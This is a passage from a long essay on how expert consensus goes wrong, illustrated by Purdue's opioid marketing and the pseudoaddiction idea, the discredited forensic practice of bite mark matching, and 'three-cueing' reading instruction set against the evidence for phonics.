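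A doctor who read or heard in a lecture, a guideline and a patient charity's materials that opioids rarely cause addiction could reasonably think that three parties had reached this conclusion separately. If one company had paid for all three, their agreement gave the doctor little more evidence than the company's salesperson had offered.

The idea of "pseudoaddiction" spread widely this way. Weissman and Haddox coined the word in 1989 in a report on a single patient, whose apparent addiction they attributed to undertreated pain. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that discussed the idea by 2014. Only 18 added an argument or an anecdote for or against it, and none tested it. In 2014 a network of clinicians who treat homeless people still advised its members to rule out pseudoaddiction before diagnosing a drug problem.

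The idea of pseudoaddiction also removed a source of feedback. Doctors would normally suspect addiction when a patient asks for more pills and runs out early, but those who believed in pseudoaddiction had a reason to take this behaviour as a sign that the dose was too low.

Gupta and colleagues did not measure how all this affected prescribing. Because they searched for documents that cited particular papers, they also can't show how important those papers were compared with sales visits and free meals. *Harmful Marketing*, a 2025 review, reports that Purdue increased its sales force from 318 to 671 and its list of targeted doctors from 33,000 to 94,000, and paid its representatives annual bonuses of up to $240,000. According to The Conversation, OxyContin prescriptions for non-cancer pain rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002.

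### Choosing whom to fund

Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that industry money can bias a whole field even when every researcher in it is honest.

Their historical example is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeats. These irregularities set off most heart attacks, so suppressing them seemed likely to save lives. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown warned in 1979 that the drugs could make the irregularity worse, and his group judged them by whether patients survived, which takes years to establish. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which takes days or weeks. Companies funded the quicker method. When Winkle found a potentially deadly side effect and began to test the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, whose views had not changed, kept his funding and published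 prolifically. Researchers like him later wrote textbooks and sat on FDA panels. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death.

Holman and Bruner then built a computer model to check that selection alone could produce this result. In the model, 20 scientists repeatedly choose between two treatments. In the example, giving no drug succeeds in 50% of cases and giving the company's drug succeeds in 45%. Each round, a scientist runs 50 to 100 trials of whichever treatment she thinks is better, then uses Bayes' rule to update her belief based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.

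The scientists measure success in different ways, so some methods overstate the drug's success rate and others understate it. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method overstates the rate by more than three percentage points. Occasionally a scientist leaves and a newcomer adopts the method of someone already there, with a probability proportional to the number of trials that person runs.

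Suppose 19 scientists remain after one leaves, each runs 75 trials, and four of them use a method that makes the company's product look good. A newcomer has a 21% chance of learning that method. The company can raise this chance without changing anyone's mind or falsifying anything, by paying for 100 extra trials by each of the four. They then run 700 of the 1,825 trials, and the chance becomes 38%. Once eight of the 19 use the method, with the same funding for each, it is 63%.

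In the simulations, the more the company spent, the less often the scientists settled on the better treatment. Differences in method made them somewhat less likely to settle on it even without the company's money. But when they all used the same method, the company had nobody to favour, so its money had no effect.

Public grants can make the problem worse. In one version of the model, a public agency funds anyone who runs at least 75 trials. A scientist who would otherwise run only 60 qualifies if the company funds 20 more. The results improved when the agency ignored company-funded trials in deciding whom to support.

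Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the company in this model knows in advance how each scientist's method will perform, which no real company could. They built a version in which the company must learn this from published results, and it still moved the field to the wrong conclusion. They also doubt that a public agency could reliably identify company-funded work, since disclosures are often incomplete. Awarding some grants at random worked well in their model and does not require the agency to identify that work.

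Selection explains part of the opioid case. Several people who wrote the 15 articles, including Portenoy, at some point consulted for or advised opioid companies, or received grants from them. Gupta and colleagues could not always establish whether the payments came before or after the articles. A scientist whom a company hired after he had published a favourable view fits the model well, and may have been sincere. But some failed to disclose their ties, whereas honest scientists in the model always disclose theirs. Purdue also did much more than select scientists who already agreed with it.

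### What Purdue admitted

Purdue has twice pleaded guilty to federal charges over its marketing of OxyContin. In 2007 the company and three executives admitted misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. According to Egilman and colleagues, Justice Department investigators had recommended charging the executives with felonies, but the department let them plead guilty to lesser offences and sealed the evidence. Purdue also gave its sales staff a deceptive template letter for answering doctors' worries about addiction, which cited Porter and Jick and misdescribed how long their patients had taken the drugs.

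The second plea followed a 2020 agreement. Purdue admitted that it had paid doctors through a speakers' programme to induce them to prescribe its drugs, and had paid a medical records company to send doctors information about their patients that encouraged more opioid prescriptions (Mulvihill, 2026, *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*). It also admitted that it had falsely told the government it had an effective programme to keep its pills off the black market. At the sentencing on 28 April 2026, Judge Madeline Cox Arleo called this "a purposeful, intentional and sophisticated crime scheme". Prosecutors charged the company but no individuals in this case.

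The sentence cleared the way for a $7.4 billion settlement of thousands of lawsuits, which took effect on 1 May 2026. The Sackler family, which owned Purdue, is to pay most of the money over 15 years and may never again sell opioids in the United States. Purdue has ceased to exist. Knoa Pharma, whose board has no connection with Purdue, has taken over its factories and may not market opioids. Individual victims can expect about $8,000 to $16,000 each. *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* (Colliander, 2026) reports that in late October a bankruptcy judge refused to halt the sale of former Purdue head Richard Sackler's mansion, which is meant to raise money for the settlement.

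Under the settlement, Purdue and the Sacklers will publish more than 30 million documents about their opioid business, according to the California Attorney General's announcement (2026). This may be the most useful term for anyone studying capture. Gupta and colleagues did not have these records, which may show whom Purdue paid, when, and whether those people already agreed with the company.

### Who objected

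Art Van Zee, a doctor in a coal-mining area of Virginia, saw OxyContin addiction spread among his patients and began to warn Purdue and the authorities around 2000. In *The Promotion and Marketing of OxyContin* (2009), he compared the company's promotion with the published evidence and reported that randomised, double-blind trials had found OxyContin about as effective and safe as ordinary oxycodone taken four times a day. An independent drug bulletin had also concluded in 2001 that oxycodone had no advantage over suitable doses of other strong opioids, so the drug's merits could not account for its sales.

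Barry Meier, a reporter for *The New York Times*, simply asked the scientists. In 2003 Jick told him that the study had not followed patients after they left hospital. Seymour Diamond, who had co-written the headache study, told the newspaper that year that Purdue's account of the risk "distorts the picture". Meier later obtained part of the sealed Justice Department record and published some of it. In his book *Dreamland* (2015), the journalist Sam Quinones described how Jick had drawn the letter's numbers from a hospital database. Juurlink, who counted the citations two years later, is a doctor and drug safety specialist, so he knew the subject even though he worked outside pain medicine.

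Apart from the sealed record, these checks required no secret data, yet they had little effect for years. Prescriptions for slow-release opioids rose from 9.3 million in 2002 to 22.9 million in 2009, well after the FDA had corrected the label and Meier had spoken to Jick. *Understanding pharmaceutical industry coalitions*, a 2026 case study of Mallinckrodt, puts the peak of American opioid dispensing in 2012, at 81.3 prescriptions per 100 people.

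The belief probably persisted for a combination of reasons. Country doctors and newspapers gave early warnings, but the specialists whom other doctors would naturally consult were reassuring, and some of them had undisclosed ties to the industry. Sealing the evidence kept the details of Purdue's conduct from the doctors who most needed them. By the time the FDA changed the label, millions of patients and prescribers had seen the old one. Critics who published a contrary paper also had to compete with a sales force that visited doctors in person, and they had no sales force of their own.

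### What a longer trial found

The dispute over addiction rested on a further assumption, that opioids relieve chronic pain better than the alternatives over the long run. For many years nobody tested this properly. Krebs, Gravely and colleagues (2018) did so in the SPACE trial, reported in *Effect of Opioid vs Nonopioid Medications on Pain-Related Function*. They recruited 240 patients with moderate to severe chronic back pain or arthritis of the hip or knee from clinics for American military veterans. They randomly assigned each patient to opioids or other painkillers, adjusted the drugs to the patient's needs, and followed the patients for 12 months.

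According to NEJM Journal Watch, both groups improved about equally in how much pain interfered with their daily lives. Pain was worse in the opioid group by about half a point on a scale of 0 to 10, a difference patients might barely notice. The opioid group also had more side effects.

The patients knew which drugs they were taking, which can distort reports of pain. But patients who expect opioids to be stronger would tend to report more relief from them, so this weakness is unlikely to explain why opioids did no better. The trial was too small and short to establish how often patients become addicted, and its results do not apply to cancer pain or pain after surgery.

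Opioids appear more effective in short trials than in long ones. *Impact of treatment duration on the effectiveness of opioid analgesia*, a 2026 meta-analysis of trials in arthritis and back pain, found that opioids beat the comparison treatments in trials averaging less than three weeks, with about one extra patient in seven getting meaningful relief. The advantage almost disappeared in trials averaging about seven weeks, and the trend was against opioids in the longest trials. The evidence from the longer trials is weaker because there are fewer of them. Still, a researcher who honestly preferred short trials would have found that opioids work, and an opioid manufacturer would have had good reason to fund that researcher.

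### Undertreated pain and the death toll

The doctors who wanted to prescribe more opioids were responding to a real problem. *At a Crossroads*, a review of opioid addiction and its treatment, describes how doctors came to recognise in the 1980s and 1990s that they often left pain untreated, and asked why only cancer patients should have opioids. In 1996 the American Pain Society urged doctors to check pain as routinely as pulse and temperature. Gupta and colleagues accept that patients with pain had few other resources, and think this made doctors more receptive to the industry's claims. Portenoy and Foley's patients had few good alternatives, and a doctor who refused opioids out of an exaggerated fear of addiction could also do harm.

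Researchers disagree about how many of the later deaths prescribing explains. *Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition and Opioid Marketing to Veterans* (2025) gives 8,050 deaths from opioid overdoses in 1999 and 84,411 in 2022. By 2022, heroin and illegally made fentanyl accounted for most of the deaths, and prescribing had been falling for a decade. Prescribing could therefore have led to many of the recent deaths only indirectly, because people began with pills and moved on to street drugs, or because pills had created a market for opioids. Some of the people who died may never have had a prescription.

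A comparison of states provides the best evidence for a large indirect effect. When OxyContin appeared, a few states required doctors to prescribe strong opioids on special triplicate forms. *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* (2025) cites internal Purdue documents in which doctors called the forms a hassle and worried about government oversight, so Purdue had reason to expect fewer sales in those states. Alpert and colleagues found that overdose deaths afterwards grew more slowly there than elsewhere, and concluded that OxyContin's launch and marketing played a leading and lasting role in the epidemic.

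The comparison measures the effect of the drug and its marketing together, so it cannot separate the effect of the belief that addiction was rare from the effects of the sales visits, the bonuses, or the pill itself, which released 12 hours' worth of oxycodone at once if someone crushed it.

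## Professional bias: matching bite marks to suspects

Professional bias is a tendency to favour the methods and beliefs on which one's own profession depends. It can sustain an error without an outside sponsor. Drug companies spent heavily to persuade doctors that opioids were safe, but no company promoted bite mark matching. American courts still let dentists testify for decades that a bruise on a victim's skin matched a suspect's teeth.

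Forensic odontology is the use of dentistry in legal investigations. Its practitioners routinely identify the dead from dental records, where they can compare the whole set of teeth, but a bite usually records only the front teeth. The examiner first decides whether an injury is a human bite. In the traditional method, the examiner then traces the biting edges of the suspect's front teeth onto a transparent sheet and lays it over a photograph of the mark. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, or PCAST (2016), found that the field had no clear standard for how closely the two must match.

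The method depends on three premises, which *Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2022) examined for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory. People's front teeth must differ substantially, skin must record the differences accurately, and an examiner must be able to compare the mark with the teeth reliably. To support the first premise, dentists often cited a 1984 paper in which Raymond Rawson and colleagues measured 397 bites in wax and put the chance of two sets of teeth matching at less than one in six trillion.

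### How courts came to accept it

In the 1950s, a Texas court admitted a bite mark in cheese as evidence against a burglar. In 1960, the British anatomist Ron Fearnhead matched bites in cheese, apples and chocolate to models of the biters' teeth, but then found that a model of a non-participant's teeth fitted one of the marks just as well. He concluded that courts should never admit identifications based on bruises in flesh.

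In 1975 a California appeal court upheld the use of three dentists' testimony about a bite mark on a dead woman's nose. The court accepted that there was no established science of bite mark identification, but reasoned that anyone in the courtroom could compare the models and photographs. The dentists considered this mark exceptionally clear, but later courts cited the decision when they admitted much poorer marks.

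At the time, many courts admitted a technique if the relevant field generally accepted it. For bite marks, judges took that field to be forensic dentistry, so the people who used the method also decided whether it was acceptable. In 1993 the Supreme Court told federal judges to consider whether a method had been tested and how often it was wrong, but by then judges could cite nearly two decades of precedent for admitting bite mark evidence.

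### Two death sentences

Haley Oliveaux, a toddler in Louisiana, died in 1993 while her mother's boyfriend, Jimmie Duncan, was looking after her. Duncan said he had left her in the bath while he washed dishes and returned to find her floating face down. The pathologist Steven Hayne and the dentist Michael West reported that marks on her body matched Duncan's teeth. In 1998 a jury convicted him of first-degree murder, and he went to death row.

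*He Was Convicted Based on Allegedly Fabricated Bite Mark Analysis* (Webster, 2025) describes a videotape in which West presses a mould of Duncan's teeth into the child's body. West did not testify at the trial because the American Board of Forensic Odontology, which certifies bite mark examiners, had suspended him for misidentifying tooth marks. He has since said he no longer considers the method reliable enough for court. A prisoner who had implicated Duncan later admitted that Duncan "never said he was guilty".

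A state judge overturned the conviction in April 2025. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Louisiana Supreme Court Affirms Lower Court’s Vacatur and Factual Innocence Finding* (2026), new expert testimony suggested that Haley had drowned by accident, and earlier head injuries could have explained her death. Haley's mother told the court she believed Duncan was innocent. The state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the decision on 29 June 2026.

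The tape raises the possibility that West made the marks he matched, so this case is a poor guide to ordinary practice. Zalman and Windell argue in *The Bite Mark Dentists and the Counterattack on Forensic Science Reform* that most errors behind wrongful convictions, including bite mark errors, come from normal human failings rather than corrupt motives.

Ray Krone's case is closer to the usual pattern. In December 1991 somebody stabbed Kim Ancona to death in the Phoenix bar where she worked and left what looked like a bite on her breast. Police had Krone, a customer with crooked front teeth, bite into Styrofoam. Rawson, the dentist who had led the 1984 study, testified that the teeth matched, and Krone was sentenced to death in 1992. Dentists for the defence disputed the match at his retrial, but the jury convicted him again in 1996. In 2002, after Krone had spent more than ten years in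 prison, DNA from Ancona's clothing pointed to Kenneth Phillips, who lived near the bar and was already in prison for a sexual offence.

### Why the profession did not find its own error

Expertise depends on prompt and clear feedback, and bite mark examiners rarely got it. They learned whether the jury convicted, and a conviction seemed to confirm their conclusions. But the verdict was partly based on the examiner's own testimony, so it was not independent confirmation.

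Researchers made the same mistake. In a 1998 study, dental experts judged whether an adult or a child had made each of 50 bites from court cases, and the researchers checked their answers against the verdicts. In a 2001 study by Arheart and Pretty, three of the four bites came from criminal cases, and the "correct" biter was the person the court had convicted. If a dentist's error had helped convict an innocent defendant, such a test would count the same error as a right answer.

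Examiners also often knew whom the police suspected. The psychologist Itiel Dror has studied how such knowledge affects fingerprint examiners. In a 2006 experiment, he and two colleagues gave five experienced examiners a pair of prints each. They said it was the pair that had led the FBI to wrongly link Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and told the examiners to ignore this background. In fact, each examiner had a pair that he himself had declared a match about five years before. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one repeated his original judgement.

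The experiment had five people and no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the story from ordinary inconsistency. In a second study that year, Dror and David Charlton gave six examiners several of their own old cases, some with misleading information such as a supposed confession. Four of the six changed at least one judgement, though some of the changes involved prints shown without misleading information. Courts can't rely on examiners who change their minds for no reason or because of what the police tell them.

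Dror and the geneticist Greg Hampikian later took DNA data from a rape case in Georgia, where the state's analysts had concluded that a suspect could not be excluded. They gave the data to 17 analysts at another laboratory, without details of the case. Twelve excluded the suspect, four called the data inconclusive and one agreed with the original finding. Differences between the laboratories' rules might explain some of the disagreement.

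None of these experiments used bite marks, which probably leave more room for such influence. FBI scientists, quoted by PCAST, found that the first examiner in the Madrid case had reinterpreted five of his original seven points to fit Mayfield's print. A dentist can go further, because everyone agrees that skin distorts a bite. Sauerwein and colleagues warn that an examiner can use distortion to explain away any difference between the mark and the suspect's teeth.

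Dentists also had financial and professional incentives to find matches. The police or the prosecution usually asked for their opinion, and a dentist who kept answering "inconclusive" was less likely to be asked again. This is an inference, not a measured effect, but Holman and Bruner modelled the same selection process for drug companies. Senior bite mark examiners also ran the board that certified new ones, so passing its tests showed that a candidate agreed with them.

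### Koppl's theory of expert failure

*Expert Failure* (2018), by the economist Roger Koppl, presents a general theory that covers such arrangements. Koppl defines an expert as anyone paid for an opinion, and assumes that experts respond to incentives and make mistakes like everyone else. He argues that they are more likely to fail when they decide for other people instead of advising them, and when they have a monopoly, so that nobody else can offer a competing opinion. A crime laboratory that works for the police often comes close to meeting both conditions, since it alone examines the evidence and the jury cannot check its work.

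Koppl has proposed breaking the monopoly by sending some evidence at random to several independent laboratories, without telling any of them what the others found, and by giving poor defendants vouchers to hire their own experts. If one examiner in six would wrongly match an innocent suspect, three independent examiners would all do so only once in 216 cases.

The arithmetic fails if the examiners share their errors, as it did for Condorcet's judges. Three dentists who learned the same rules and look at the same distorted bruise may well make the same mistake. Krone's second jury heard dentists on both sides and still convicted him. Competition between dentists could expose a careless opinion, but hardly anyone involved had a reason to say that the whole method was worthless. DNA laboratories did not depend on bite marks and could identify the true biter. They fit Koppl's theory better than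 the rival dentists do, because he wants competition from outsiders who are free to enter, not just more insiders.

### Testing the premises

The six-trillion figure came from multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the measurements are unrelated. If one person in ten has a rotated left incisor and one in ten a rotated right one, then one in 100 has both when the two are unrelated, but one in ten has both when they always occur together. Rawson and his colleagues assumed that their measurements were unrelated, and never compared the 397 bites with one another to see whether any matched.

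Mary Bush and colleagues made the comparison in 2011 with laser scans of 344 sets of teeth. Under the 1984 assumptions, the chance of finding even one match across five teeth was less than one in a million, but they found 32. Only about one in every 1,800 possible pairs matched, so front teeth do differ a good deal, and a perfect record of them could narrow a list of suspects considerably.

Skin records bite marks imperfectly. Lewis and Marroquin (2015) pressed a stamp of a few teeth into the shoulders of 40 volunteers, who held their arms in one of four positions. The width of individual teeth in the marks was off by as much as 54%, and the width of the arch by as much as 42%. Bush's group had earlier used one set of teeth to make repeated bites in corpses, and found that no two marks looked the same. In living skin, swelling, bruising and healing can also change the mark.

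The third premise concerns the examiners. Freeman and Pretty (2015), in *Construct Validity of Bitemark Assessments Using the ABFO Bitemark Decision Tree*, sent photographs of 100 injuries, without case information, to 103 dentists certified by the American Board of Forensic Odontology. Thirty-nine finished, or 38 by PCAST's count. The study first asked whether there was enough evidence to give an opinion at all. PCAST reports that the dentists all agreed on this for only four of the injuries, and that at least 90% agreed for only 20. Critics often mistake these figures for disagreement over whether the injuries were bites. Across all three of the study's questions, including whether the injury was a bite and whether individual teeth were visible, agreement reached 90% in only eight cases.

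The examiners' disagreement was real and large, although having only 4 unanimous verdicts in 100 makes it look worse than it was. If 38 examiners each had a 95% chance of giving the standard answer, independently of the others, they would all agree on only about 14 injuries in 100. But at least 90% of them would agree on about 88, compared with the 20 that Freeman and Pretty found.

In an Australian study, 15 forensic dentists looked at six marks, five of which living victims had confirmed as bites. Opinions varied widely on all six, most of all among dentists with over 20 years' experience. One was certain that an image showed a bite because he had seen a similar case that year. Another, also citing experience, had "never seen anything like that". In 2016 Reesu and Brown showed British forensic dentists the same marks twice, eight weeks apart, and found that individuals' opinions changed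 between viewings.

People can agree and all be wrong, so these studies do not measure accuracy. For that, the researcher has to know who made the bite. PCAST found only a handful of studies that tried to measure it:

| Study | Examiners | Task | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 2 | Match bites in pig skin to the 24 people who made them | 28% wrong when fresh, 65% after an hour, 84% after a day |
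| 2001 (Arheart and Pretty) | 32 certified dentists | Compare four bites with seven sets of teeth | 11% of wrong pairings judged at least a possible match |
| 2001 (another team) | 10 certified dentists | Choose between two possible sources, ten times | 15.9% false matches |
| 2010 | 9 certified dentists, among 29 examiners | Compare bites on live pigs with three people's teeth | 17% false matches when the true biter was absent |

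In the 1975 study, guessing would have produced 96% errors, and examiners did better than that when bites were photographed immediately. But real investigators rarely get photographs that early, and when bites were photographed the next day, the examiners did only a little better than guessing.

Most of these tests were also easier than casework because the true biter was always among the choices, so an examiner could succeed by picking the closest fit. In a criminal case, the police may have the wrong person, and the closest fit is then an innocent person. In the 2010 study, when the true biter's teeth were not among the choices, even the certified dentists wrongly declared a match about one time in six.

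A false-match rate of one in six would severely limit what a match can prove. Suppose that ten people are equally likely to have bitten the victim, and that examiners always recognise the true biter. A match then multiplies the odds that a particular suspect is the biter by six, from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%. The studies were small and done on pigs, so the rate in casework could be higher or lower, and no one had measured it when the dentists testified.

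### What the critics asked for

Outside critics wanted researchers to give examiners bite marks from known sources, tell them nothing about the case, and count how often they were wrong. PCAST calls this a black-box study because it measures only the examiners' answers, not how they reached them. A critic can therefore ask for one without knowing how to read a bite mark.

Many of those who pressed for such tests came from other fields. Chris Fabricant, who represents Duncan, is a defence lawyer at the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. The statistician Karen Kafadar reviewed the raw data from Freeman and Pretty's study for the President's council. Saks, Albright, Bohan and colleagues (2016), who wrote *Forensic bitemark identification*, included lawyers, a neuroscientist and a physicist. These outsiders relied heavily on dentists, who included Freeman, Pretty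 and nearly everyone else who ran the error-rate tests. The dentists had the teeth, the photographs and access to certified examiners, but outsiders were readier to say what the results meant for the courts.

Three official reviews agreed with the critics. In 2009, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the science was insufficient to support a conclusive match. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) found the method far from scientifically valid. It thought the prospects of making the method valid were low, so it advised against spending much money on the attempt. PCAST then invited the Justice Department and others to send any suitable studies it had missed. According to PCAST's addendum, the department eventually replied that it had none.

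NIST reviewed more than 400 sources and found that the data did not support any of the three premises. It made only minor changes to the draft before finalising the review in March 2023. Soon afterwards the federal body that coordinates forensic standards barred its dental subcommittee from writing standards for recognising or comparing bite marks, as *Is "Bitemark Analysis" Better than "Bitemark Comparisons"?* (2023) reports.

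### The dentists and prosecutors reply

Three dental organisations replied jointly to NIST in *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*, published by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences. They conceded that DNA had proved some past opinions wrong, but said that the known errors dated from the 1980s and 1990s and that forensic dentists had long since stopped assigning a bite to one individual. The board's 2018 guidelines do limit examiners to saying that a suspect is excluded, that a suspect is not excluded, or that the evidence is inconclusive.

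The new wording is more modest, but a jury that hears that the defendant "is not excluded" still needs to know how many other people would not be excluded either, and nobody has the figures. The organisations defend exclusion as a safeguard for the innocent and point out that forensic dentists helped free Robert Lee Stinson, who was wrongly convicted. But exclusion relies on marks in skin as much as matching does. Distortion can make a mark appear to show a missing tooth or a gap that the biter doesn't have, so an examiner could also exclude the guilty person.

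Their objection to the agreement studies is stronger. The examiners in those studies may have had no shared definition of a bite mark, and nobody had set a minimum quality for the photographs. The organisations say the results may therefore reflect poor training rather than a flaw in the method. That could be true of the method, but it doesn't defend past testimony, because the people tested were those the profession had certified to give it.

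The organisations also noted that the Innocence Project's website listed only eight flawed bite mark cases out of 204, compared with 58 involving blood and body fluid tests. These counts don't show how often each method fails. Bite marks feature in very few trials, so even a very unreliable method would produce few wrongful convictions. The organisations also asked how many bite mark opinions DNA had confirmed, which is a fair question, but answering it would require a complete record of cases.

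In an earlier defence, a 2018 editorial examined by Zalman and Windell, eleven forensic dentists avoided the question of accuracy. The dentists argued that wrongful convictions usually have several causes, that standards had improved and that critics had questionable motives. They cited the 2009 review without answering its scientific criticism, and they did not mention the 2016 review. Zalman and Windell attribute this response to groupthink and to the discomfort of admitting that one's work has harmed innocent people. Their explanation is plausible, but they are critics themselves and did not test it on the dentists.

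Prosecutors have tended to defend convictions more than the method. In Duncan's case they argued that bite mark analysis was an accepted technique at the time of his trial, which is true. The district attorney also said he did not need the bite marks, because Duncan had been alone with Haley. Being alone with her gave Duncan the opportunity to kill her, but there was no murder if she drowned by accident. Some practitioners warned that excluding bite marks would make it harder to convict guilty people. PCAST replied that the solution would be to develop a valid method rather than admit an invalid one. Investigators can already swab a fresh bite for saliva, which can yield DNA evidence that doesn't depend on matching the mark to someone's teeth.

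### In court by late 2026

None of the reviews binds a judge. In 2016 the Texas Forensic Science Commission recommended that Texas courts stop admitting bite mark comparisons until research supported them, but it could not require them to. Dentists remain divided. A 2024 review, *Evaluation of Bitemark Analysis's Potential Application in Forensic Identification*, describes the method as significantly important, whereas *Forensic Odontology in the Digital Era*, from 2025, says its role as a primary means of identification has diminished considerably.

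Most of the recent legal action concerns old convictions. By 2025 the Innocence Project had counted 32 people who were convicted largely on bite mark evidence since 1982 and later exonerated. Duncan is not yet on the Death Penalty Information Center's list of exonerations because the district attorney had said he would retry Duncan even if he lost the appeal. Webster (2026), in *Louisiana Supreme Court Frees Death Row Prisoner*, counts Duncan as the tenth prisoner freed after a conviction based partly on West and Hayne's evidence. In July 2026 Oregon released Robert Lyons, whom police had arrested in 1989 for a murder in Eugene, based on bite mark analysis (Wilson, 2026, *A 1989 Eugene murder conviction relied on junk science*).

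In Alabama, Charles McCrory has been in prison since 1985 for the murder of his wife. Segura and Smith (2026) report in *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife’s Murder* that only a supposed bite mark connected him to the crime. His trial lawyer recalls that his own dentist sat through the expert testimony and said, "There's no way that guy can say that." On 21 September 2026 a federal judge overturned the conviction, calling bite mark analysis "nothing more than rank speculation", and gave the state six months to retry McCrory or release him. The state's attorney general asked the judge to reconsider, and as of 28 October McCrory was still in prison.

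## Ideological commitment: teaching children to guess words from context

For decades, many American primary schools taught beginners to work out an unfamiliar word from the picture, the rest of the sentence and perhaps the first letter. Teachers believed that good readers do much the same. Psychologists began to publish evidence against this belief in the 1970s, but in 2019 publishers were still selling schools teaching materials based on it. The capture was more ideological than commercial. Publishers profited from the method, but many of its defenders sincerely believed in it because it matched their convictions about how children learn.

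### Reading as a guessing game

In *At a Loss for Words*, the journalist Emily Hanford (2019) traces the theory to a paper that the education professor Kenneth Goodman presented in 1967. Goodman called reading a "psycholinguistic guessing game". He argued that readers predict each word and take in only enough print to check the prediction. In his account, they use three kinds of cue: the letters, the grammar of the sentence, and what would make sense. Goodman wrote that as a child improves, "he uses increasingly fewer graphic cues", meaning letters.

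Marie Clay, a psychologist in New Zealand, reached similar conclusions independently and used them to design Reading Recovery, a one-to-one tutoring programme for struggling first-graders. Goodman's theory became the basis of "whole language", an approach that had spread across the United States by the late 1980s. Whole-language teachers surrounded children with meaningful texts and explained letter sounds only when needed. Many teachers learned the theory as "three-cueing" or MSV, which stands for meaning, structure and visual information.

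Goodman and Clay both listened to children reading aloud and noted their mistakes. If a child said "horse" for "house", the teacher would conclude that the child was relying too much on the look of the word and should think more about the meaning. But mistakes mainly show what children do when they can't read a word, so they are weak evidence of how skilled readers recognise words.

Hanford describes a filmed kindergarten lesson from Units of Study, a popular programme by Lucy Calkins. The class is reading a book in which every sentence is the same except for the last word, and the children have already memorised "look", "at" and "the". On a page with a picture of a butterfly, the teacher has covered the last word with a sticky note. She guesses that it is "butterfly", uncovers it and points out that it starts with a "b". The children shout, "Look at the butterfly!" They have not had to read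 beyond the first letter, and "bug" would also have fitted the picture and the "b".

Margaret Goldberg, a reading coach in Oakland, California, saw how guessing from context could lead a child to misread a sentence. A first-grader named Rodney came to "My little dog likes to eat with me", beside a picture of a girl with an ice cream and a dog with a bone. He read it as "My dog likes to lick his bone". His version made sense and matched the picture, so he carried on without noticing the mistake.

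### How skilled readers recognise words

If Goodman was right, skilled readers should rely on context more than beginners do. Keith Stanovich and Richard West set out to test this as graduate students in the 1970s. Stanovich recalls in an interview with West (*SRCD Oral History Interview*, 2008) that the result was the exact opposite of what the leading theories predicted.

In *Mechanisms of sentence context effects in reading*, Stanovich and West (1979) timed how long people took to say a word that appeared after they had read an unfinished sentence aloud, such as "the boy swam underneath the". The word either fit the sentence ("bridge") or clashed with it. In other trials, the word followed only "the", so readers had no sentence to help them.

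In their first experiment, published in 1978, a fitting sentence helped fourth-graders, sixth-graders and adults by similar amounts, though poorer readers tended to benefit more. A clashing sentence slowed the children but not the adults. The researchers suspected that adults recognise a printed word before a mistaken expectation has time to interfere. If so, a clashing sentence should slow adults too when the print is hard to see. They tested this on 24 university students, using filters to make some of the words faint.

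| Average time to say the word (milliseconds) | Sentence fits | No sentence | Sentence clashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear print | 451 | 466 | 474 |
| Faint print | 687 | 736 | 824 |

A clashing sentence slowed the students by only 8 milliseconds when the print was clear, which could easily be chance, but by 88 milliseconds when the print was faint. People therefore seem to fall back on context when they are slow to recognise a word, whether because the print is faint or because they read poorly.

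A fitting sentence sped up the adults a little too, so these experiments do not show that good readers ignore context. The test sentences were also unusually predictable, and saying single words aloud differs from ordinary reading. But Hanford reports that later experiments confirmed the main result, and that scientists who study reading do not dispute it.

Eye-tracking studies of ordinary reading show that readers look directly at about 70% of the words in a text and skip the rest, which might seem to support Goodman's idea that they only sample the print. *Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading* (Heilbron, van Haren and colleagues, 2023) examined why readers skip words, using eye-movement records from 108 people who read texts ranging from single paragraphs to a whole novel. It used a language model to estimate how predictable each word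 was, and a second model to estimate how well readers could identify the word before looking straight at it.

A word's length and its distance from where the eye last rested accounted for 94% of the variation in skipping that the models could explain. Predictability added almost nothing. Readers apparently skip words mostly because the words are short and close by, and they often look back after skipping one that was hard to make out.

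Readers did spend less time on the words they looked at when those words were predictable. Wong, Reichle and Veldre (2024) review some 40 years of research in *Prediction in reading*. They conclude that prediction is a real and flexible part of understanding text, but note that few words in ordinary text are highly predictable. Goodman was right that readers predict, but prediction is too unreliable to replace reading the letters.

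### What happened to the children

A mistaken theory of skilled reading could still suggest a good way to teach beginners, so the teaching method needed a separate test. In 2000 the National Reading Panel, convened by the US Congress, pooled 38 experiments on systematic phonics, which teaches the links between letters and sounds in a planned order. Bowers (2020) summarises the results in *Reconsidering the Evidence That Systematic Phonics Is More Effective Than Alternative Methods*. Children taught this way finished 0.41 standard deviations ahead of the comparison groups, enough to move an average child to about the 66th percentile. The advantage was 0.67 for reading regularly spelled words and 0.27 for comprehension.

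Only 12 of the studies compared phonics with whole language. They found an advantage of 0.31 for phonics, but none of them assigned children at random. The panel's analysis supports teaching phonics, but it doesn't isolate the effect of telling children to guess.

Research on Reading Recovery comes closer, because Clay built cueing into the programme. CPRE (2016), a consortium of education researchers, describes an earlier evaluation that included a randomised trial of nearly 7,000 pupils in more than 1,200 schools. Tutored children were ahead at first. Henry May, who led the research, then followed pupils into third and fourth grade.

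For the longer study he used a regression discontinuity design. Schools tested first-graders and offered tutoring to those who scored below a cutoff. Children just below the cutoff are very similar to those just above it, so a jump in later results at the cutoff is probably an effect of the programme. According to Education Week (2022), each school contributed at least seven pupils from just below the cutoff and three from just above.

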